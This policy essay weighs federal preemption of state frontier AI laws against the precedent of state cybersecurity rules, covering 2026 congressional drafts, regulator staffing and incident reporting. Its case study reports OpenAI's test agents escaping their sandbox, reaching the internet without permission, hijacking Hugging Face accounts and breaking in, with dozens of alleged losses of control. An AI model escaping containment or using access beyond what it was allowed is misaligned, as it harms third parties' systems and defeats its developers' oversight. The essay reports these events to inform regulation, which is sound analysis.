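Congress could settle most of this with a statute. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in whether they set a maximum or a minimum for state rules, the same choice that divided lawmakers over breach notices.

| Proposal | What happens to state frontier AI rules | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft (June) | A three-year bar on laws about AI development; states may enforce the federal standards | The failed federal breach bills |
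| Senate draft (September) | Federal law overrides state AI laws, and the government can block a model's release | Nuclear licensing |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | A federal maximum in three areas |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act (November) | More protective state laws survive | Gramm-Leach-Bliley, the financial-privacy law |

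The June draft came from a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes an explanatory document in which Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, but states could not make them stricter.

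Unlike most of the bills that would have replaced state breach laws, this draft offered a fairly close substitute for what it removed. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, under definitions much like California's, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

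Steinhauser's test is sensible, and the draft comes close to passing it on transparency. Its weakness is that it would keep states from responding to surprises. SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover the July hack, and California began work on a fix within months. If a federal maximum had the same gap, everyone would have had to wait for Congress, which has failed for more than a year to pass a long-term renewal of a popular information-sharing law. The three-year limit reduces this problem, but three years is a long time in AI.

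The Senate draft does more to address the danger. Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have led the negotiations. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays Reuters reporting that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

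This proposal fits Frazier's argument best. If federal experts decide whether a model may be released, a state that applied its own test could undo their decision, as a state could once have blocked a reactor that federal inspectors had approved. Cybersecurity offers no precedent for such a system, because companies can sell most software without federal approval. But even this system would not need to exclude every state duty, since a state could receive a copy of an incident report without second-guessing the federal decision to allow the release.

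The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced later, is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on incident reports, outside audits or the disclosure of risks. Those three areas make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law require, so the bill would stop states from expanding the kind of rule that interferes least with training. It would leave generally applicable state laws in place, which would presumably protect claims like Bonta's against OpenAI.

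On November 19 Trahan released an explanation of a revised version that calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and Gramm-Leach-Bliley, which has a similar rule, gives that decision to a federal agency. The comparison isn't always simple. New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, but only California gives whistleblowers special protection, and a federal law might be stronger on one point and weaker on the other. Congress would do better to compare individual provisions than whole laws.

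A federal minimum would also leave developers filing similar reports with several governments. The equivalence clauses in California's and New York's laws already partly address this, and a federal bill could build on them by creating one form that all three governments accept.

### What has usually led Congress to preempt

Fu and Phillips-Robins found three common reasons why Congress displaced state laws on earlier technologies: conflicting rules were breaking up a national industry, one state was imposing a bad rule on everyone else, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress usually replaced the state rules with a federal one. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not just forbid states to legislate on a subject; it must also regulate the private companies involved. A bare moratorium on state AI laws, like the one the Senate rejected in July 2025, could be challenged on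 that ground.

In September 2025, the first reason was weak because states had mostly regulated particular uses of AI. It is a little stronger now that three states have frontier AI laws and Illinois's audits already set it apart from the other two. But these differences add work for developers without making compliance impossible, and developers have said they can accept the common approach.

For the second reason, the best precedent is Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it. Vermont was the only state with such a rule in force, most experts thought the foods posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Colorado seemed to be in a similar position on AI until it rewrote its law. California could take its place if it adopts the November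 recommendations. Even if no other state copied California, developers would probably build one model to its standard. It is much less clear whether California's rule would be a bad one than it was for food labels, because the state's worry about uncontrolled AI agents follows an actual attack.

The third reason is the strongest. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought model development was the best candidate for federal regulation, partly because of its national-security risks. They also warned that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, a risk that supporters of preemption sometimes overlook. Critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. A company that supports preemption to avoid California's paperwork could end up waiting for federal permission to release a model.

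By their account, Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. It missed that moment with breach notices, because within a few years most states had their own laws, and officials and lawyers had learned to work with them. With three frontier AI laws in place, Congress still has time to write a national standard without dismantling dozens of state systems.

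The new Congress will probably be less willing to set a maximum. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. It predicts that the midterm results will leave the patchwork of state laws in place but may produce a federal standard. Trahan's floor therefore has better prospects than it did in June. It would still need the signature of a President who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

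## Where frontier AI resembles cybersecurity and where it does not

States may have the legal power to regulate frontier AI and still do it badly. Defenders of state laws point to cybersecurity as a reason for confidence. Their argument has four steps:

1. State cybersecurity rules deal with matters that also concern national security agencies.
2. These rules have coexisted with the work of those agencies for more than twenty years.
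3. Frontier AI resembles cybersecurity in the features that made this possible.
4. So state regulation of frontier AI is workable.

Most of the doubt about this precedent is over whether frontier AI resembles cybersecurity. Cybersecurity clearly involves national security, since Russian spies carried out the SolarWinds intrusion. States also regulate it alongside federal security agencies, although they failed when they tried to investigate phone companies' help to the NSA.

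Part 500 is a counterexample to the claim that states can't regulate *anything* touching national security, regardless of how closely frontier AI resembles cybersecurity. The narrower objection that frontier AI is different needs a fuller answer.

State and federal agencies have coexisted in cybersecurity largely because states asked companies about their own defenses and left investigating intruders to the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Companies could usually comply with all the rules at once, and regulators kept sensitive reports confidential. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar in all of these ways, so they probably won't obstruct federal security work.

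The differences between frontier AI and cybersecurity mostly affect whether a state regulator can do the job and whether its rules make anyone safer. A state AI program could avoid conflict with federal agencies simply because it did too little to interfere with their work.

### No license and no examiners

DFS can take away an insurer's license, but AI developers don't need a license. New York only requires them to register, and the fine for failing to register is small.

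For states regulating frontier AI, having no license to revoke matters less than lacking the access that comes with one. DFS can seldom threaten to revoke a major lender's license, and attorneys general have enforced breach-notification laws for two decades without licensing anyone. But the access that comes with a license let DFS's examiners find break-ins that Rocket Mortgage had not reported. California's attorney general cannot send examiners into OpenAI, and had to use subpoenas after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

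OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published both its own technical report and an independent one. No court has decided who is right. OpenAI chose what went into its own report, whereas a bank has much less control over what a DFS examiner sees. A legislature could close this gap by giving DFS the power to examine developers, without creating a license that DFS could withdraw.

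### Very few companies

DFS regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, while only a handful of companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. A small office could therefore read every framework closely and get to know the people responsible for each one.

The small number of developers also makes it harder to learn from comparing them. After SolarWinds, DFS could compare dozens of companies and see that poor maintenance was common. With five or six developers, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a failure came from a bad practice or from chance.

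Anonymity is also harder to preserve in frontier AI. New York must anonymize its yearly summaries of incidents, but there are so few developers that readers will often be able to guess which one had the incident. A developer that expects this has another reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

A regulator's mistake also does more harm when an industry has few companies. If DFS wrongly suspends one insurance broker, customers can find another, but a wrong order against a leading AI developer could interrupt the work of millions of people and possibly of federal agencies. This is a reason to be cautious about orders, but it hardly applies to reporting requirements.

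### Unsettled safety methods

New York could require multi-factor authentication because nearly everyone agreed that it worked, but no one has an equally well-tested way to keep a capable AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules, bills and voluntary commitments, and found that all of them called for a safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce risk. They differed much more on outside testing. Lawmakers included an outside testing requirement in the first version of the RAISE Act and added one to SB 53 in July 2025, but removed both before the final text.

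Letting each developer write its own framework avoids this problem, but a company that writes the rule it must follow can also claim to know best what the rule means. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Disputes over interpretation also arise under Part 500, but DFS, not the regulated company, wrote the text.

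Much of a developer's safety work is ordinary security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing. A bank examiner would recognize this failure, which concerns whether warnings reach the people who need them. A state could require developers to have a tested response plan, as Part 500 does, without knowing how to train a well-behaved model.

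### Rare disasters and frequent near misses

Although hackers steal data every day, researchers still disagree about whether breach-notification laws have reduced identity theft. It would be far harder to measure the effect of a frontier AI law meant to prevent an event that may never happen.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a law cuts it in half. The chance of twenty years without one would be about 82% without the law and 90% with it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.1 times as likely with the law, so they would be very weak evidence that it worked. The law could still be well worth having, since half a percentage point a year is a large reduction in the risk of a disaster, but a record like the one for breach-notification laws could not show this.

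Near misses are more common. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, and that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. If regulators received reports of such events, they could compare developers' responses and look for repeated mistakes. As with data breaches, a rise in reported events might only mean fuller reporting.

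Current AI laws mostly require developers to report the wrong events. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that a report sent only after deaths or enormous damage gives the government little information it wouldn't already have. They would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody was hurt. This would bring AI law closer to Part 500.

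### Reports that contain dangerous knowledge

A company's report to DFS might describe a server that it failed to update. That information is useful to hackers until the company fixes the server. If an AI developer reports how its model gave someone useful advice about making a pathogen, the advice stays dangerous even after the developer fixes the model.

New York limits this danger by requiring little detail. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could probably complete the form without revealing anything dangerous. But Arnold and Llerena complain that such a report would leave out most of what officials need to know, such as how the developer detected the problem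 and whether there had been earlier warnings.

One proposal is to require a brief notice first in urgent cases, then a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident. A state official could read the most sensitive parts of that report at the developer's office, without taking a copy. This would be inconvenient but manageable, because there are so few developers.

### Who has the expertise

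The agencies involved differ greatly in staff and access:

| Body | Recent staffing | What it can learn from frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| DFS, outside its AI office | Specialist cybersecurity division since 2019 | Little directly; it examines financial companies |
| DIGIT, the AI office in DFS | First full-time hire announced in September 2026 | Registrations since November 2026; incident reports and quarterly summaries from January 2027 |
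| CISA | About 250 new employees on the way | Mainly what companies volunteer, until CIRCIA takes effect |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Technical researchers who test models | Results of its own tests before release, by agreement with developers |

The figure for CISA comes from Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. It counts only new employees, who will rebuild core teams rather than form an AI office. Even so, the gap is large. DIGIT is still filling its management jobs. The New York State Department of Financial Services has advertised for two assistant directors, one for policy and one for operations, to help carry out the RAISE Act. Neither job title suggests a role in testing models.

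Attorneys general are also adding staff. New York's has begun hiring for an AI unit, and California's planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain. These hires could help investigate a company after something goes wrong, which takes different skills from judging whether a new model is dangerous.

CAISI is much better placed to judge that. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot compel developers to take part. DIGIT will be able to demand some documents, but it will not have the testers to evaluate models. It would make sense for the two to work together, and the RAISE Act lets DFS send reports to other government bodies. Federal agencies might share information less freely with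 the state, partly because state regulators usually lack security clearances.

Arnold and Llerena, who favor stronger reporting laws, accept that the federal government will often be "the central actor" when national security is at stake. They find it odd that some state laws restrict sharing reports about companies' internal use of AI, because those reports may be the ones federal agencies most need.

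States could also rely on outside experts. After the Hugging Face attack, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. Illinois already requires independent audits. Regulators would still need staff who could understand the audits, but reading a good report critically takes fewer specialists than producing one.

### Who had to hear about the Hugging Face attack

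When OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the main American reporting rules applied, or would have applied, as follows:

| Rule | Recipient | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | DFS | Not in force, and probably not under its definition |
| Part 500 | DFS | Only from a company that needs a DFS license |
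| State breach laws | People affected, often also a state agency | Only if the agents obtained listed personal data |
| SEC rule | Investors | Only from a listed company |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Not in force |

SB 53 is the closest case, because a model's deception can count as an incident even when nobody is hurt, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it was arguable whether the attack met each part of this definition. The link to catastrophe was the hardest to show, because the attack caused limited financial harm.

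California's AI law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. OpenAI's later statements also weaken its position slightly. In August the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." A state lawyer arguing that the attack showed increased catastrophic risk would quote that statement. Still, in July a developer could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

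The breach laws would not have helped much either. According to Stanciuc, the state says some of OpenAI's agents reached other organizations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. In most states, exposing those details alone doesn't require a breach notice. Where it does, the duty to notify would normally fall on the organization that held the records, not on OpenAI.

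CIRCIA may not fill the gap when it takes effect. Alex Goryachev, a technology writer, argues that it does not clearly cover AI developers or a platform like Hugging Face. The White House has a separate plan for overseeing the most powerful models, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents. Officials showed the plan to companies in early August, after the attack, but did not let them take pictures, so the companies were relying on memory. Anyone who wants states to leave the subject to the federal government should consider how little it currently requires.

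### Who was told

Government bodies heard about the attack, although the law probably didn't require anyone to tell them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, without naming them. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to say whether OpenAI had contacted it. OpenAI's first announcement, on July 21, named no government body, but a spokesperson later said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

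Accounts also differ on how and when OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. Stanciuc writes that, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone had told the FBI. These accounts may be reconcilable, but a regulator should not have to piece together what happened from news stories and blog posts.

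States got involved soon afterward under their general powers. By August 4, fifteen attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California opened an investigation in September. It subpoenaed the company that autumn, just after reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its own probe of AI developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). There is no public sign that the state and federal inquiries have obstructed each other, though it is early to judge.

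In cybersecurity, the FBI normally treats a hacked bank as a victim, but in this case the attack came from OpenAI's own systems. An AI developer in this position may fear the FBI as much as a state regulator. Limits on how governments can use incident reports, like those in CIRCIA, encourage victims to come forward. Lawmakers should think carefully before giving the same protection to a company whose system did the hacking.

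### What the RAISE Act would have changed

The RAISE Act would probably have changed little if it had been in force. It defines an incident the same way SB 53 does. Even if the attack had qualified, and OpenAI's 72-hour reporting period had started on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company told the public. OpenAI's announcement also contained more information than the state's form requires.

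The act would have given New York's attorney general another way to sue if OpenAI had broken its own framework. It also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the incident to DFS, though DFS would not have had to review the report.

DFS's power to write rules could make a bigger difference, because the text from the New York State Senate is, on its face, broad enough to allow a rule requiring developers to report a serious loss of control even if nobody is hurt. A developer might challenge such a rule as a way around the legislature's definition, but the argument for it seems reasonable.

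An early report might have been useful in this case. OpenAI's team saw the unauthorized internet access about six weeks before the main attack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had already hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses there in May. If OpenAI had notified DFS at the end of that month, DFS's staff would not have known how to repair OpenAI's systems, but they could have asked whether the problem was fixed and who had checked. To answer, OpenAI would have had to tell its leaders about the warning. OpenAI might also have sent nothing, because the company says it did not yet understand the wider significance of what it had seen.

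### A model that breaks encryption

Suppose a developer's model finds a serious flaw in a type of encryption that banks, phones and governments use. The model has done what its users asked, nobody has stolen it, and nobody has been hurt.

This discovery would not be a "critical safety incident" under either state's law, because the definition covers only harm and certain kinds of misbehavior. If human hackers learned of the flaw and used it to steal $2 billion without the model's help, the theft might not count either. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

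The discovery could still reach a state through a quarterly summary. If the developer assessed whether using the model internally created a catastrophic risk, it would have to summarize that assessment for DFS. The act's right to redact for national security covers documents the developer publishes, but not these confidential summaries. The developer could keep its summary general, but it would have to decide this without clear guidance from the law.

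The people who can repair the flaw should hear about it first, including those who maintain the affected software and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal encryption standards and houses CAISI. The NSA also needs to know, because it protects the government's most sensitive systems. But it shouldn't be the only recipient, because it also spies on foreign communications and might be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret.

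An early report to a state could do serious harm. A description of the flaw would be one of the most valuable documents a foreign intelligence service could steal, and every additional copy would make theft easier. Even a report that named only the type of encryption would help experts find the flaw. The damage might be permanent, since an intelligence service that had stored years of encrypted messages could then read them.

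DFS would become useful once there was a fix. It could order insurers and lenders to replace the faulty encryption, find out which had done so, and press those that hadn't. It did much the same after SolarWinds, when the problem was already public. Before a fix existed, DFS would need to know at most that there had been a serious discovery and that the developer had told the right federal agency.

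A good state rule would therefore let a developer delay its technical account for a limited time while federal agencies and software makers prepared a fix. New York should also be careful with its equivalence clause, which makes developers copy DFS on each federal report. This is sensible for most incidents, but if a future federal standard also covered dangerous discoveries, New York might receive the details of a flaw on the first day, when it could do nothing with them.

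### Which rules the precedent supports

The precedent is strongest for security programs. Frontier developers need to protect their models from theft, limit who can use administrator accounts, isolate risky tests and detect intruders. DFS has enforced similar duties against financial companies since 2020. Although states have the most experience in this area, their AI laws only require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased models and to follow that description.

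Requiring incident reports is also well supported. A state can receive a report without judging whether a model is safe, and an unnecessary report is usually a small burden. The encryption example justifies exempting a small class of discoveries, but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The precedent is a little weaker for published frameworks. Companies do not publish the security programs required by Part 500, so there is no long record of what happens when companies must publish such plans. Publication does let outside researchers criticize a framework, which partly makes up for a state's lack of experts. Part 500 provides a precedent for independent audits by requiring them of the largest financial companies, but auditors would have fewer established controls to check at an AI developer than at a bank.

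The precedent offers little support for letting a state approve or block a model. No state has required software companies to get its permission before releasing a program, and deciding whether a model is safe depends on the least settled methods. Such a power could also put a state in direct conflict with the federal government. CAISI might test a model and want federal agencies to use it to find flaws in their networks, while a state ordered the developer to withhold it. The federal government has already restricted access to particular models itself. In June 2026, CSIS reports, it used export controls to keep people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

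An emergency shutdown power is easier to defend than a system of advance approval, because a shutdown would be temporary and would respond to a visible danger. CSIS found that the idea had lost support after SB 1047, but California's November recommendations revived it, and Spangler reports that Governor Hochul has said New York could look into a "kill switch". This power is useful only if the state learns of the danger in time. In July, OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its agents until after Hugging Face had contained it, so a state shutdown order would have come too late to stop it.

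Banking is a better precedent for shutdowns than cybersecurity. In March 2023 DFS closed Signature Bank, a large New York lender, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the same day. But DFS already supervised the bank, and a federal agency was ready to protect its depositors. A state that shut down a frontier model would have neither advantage.
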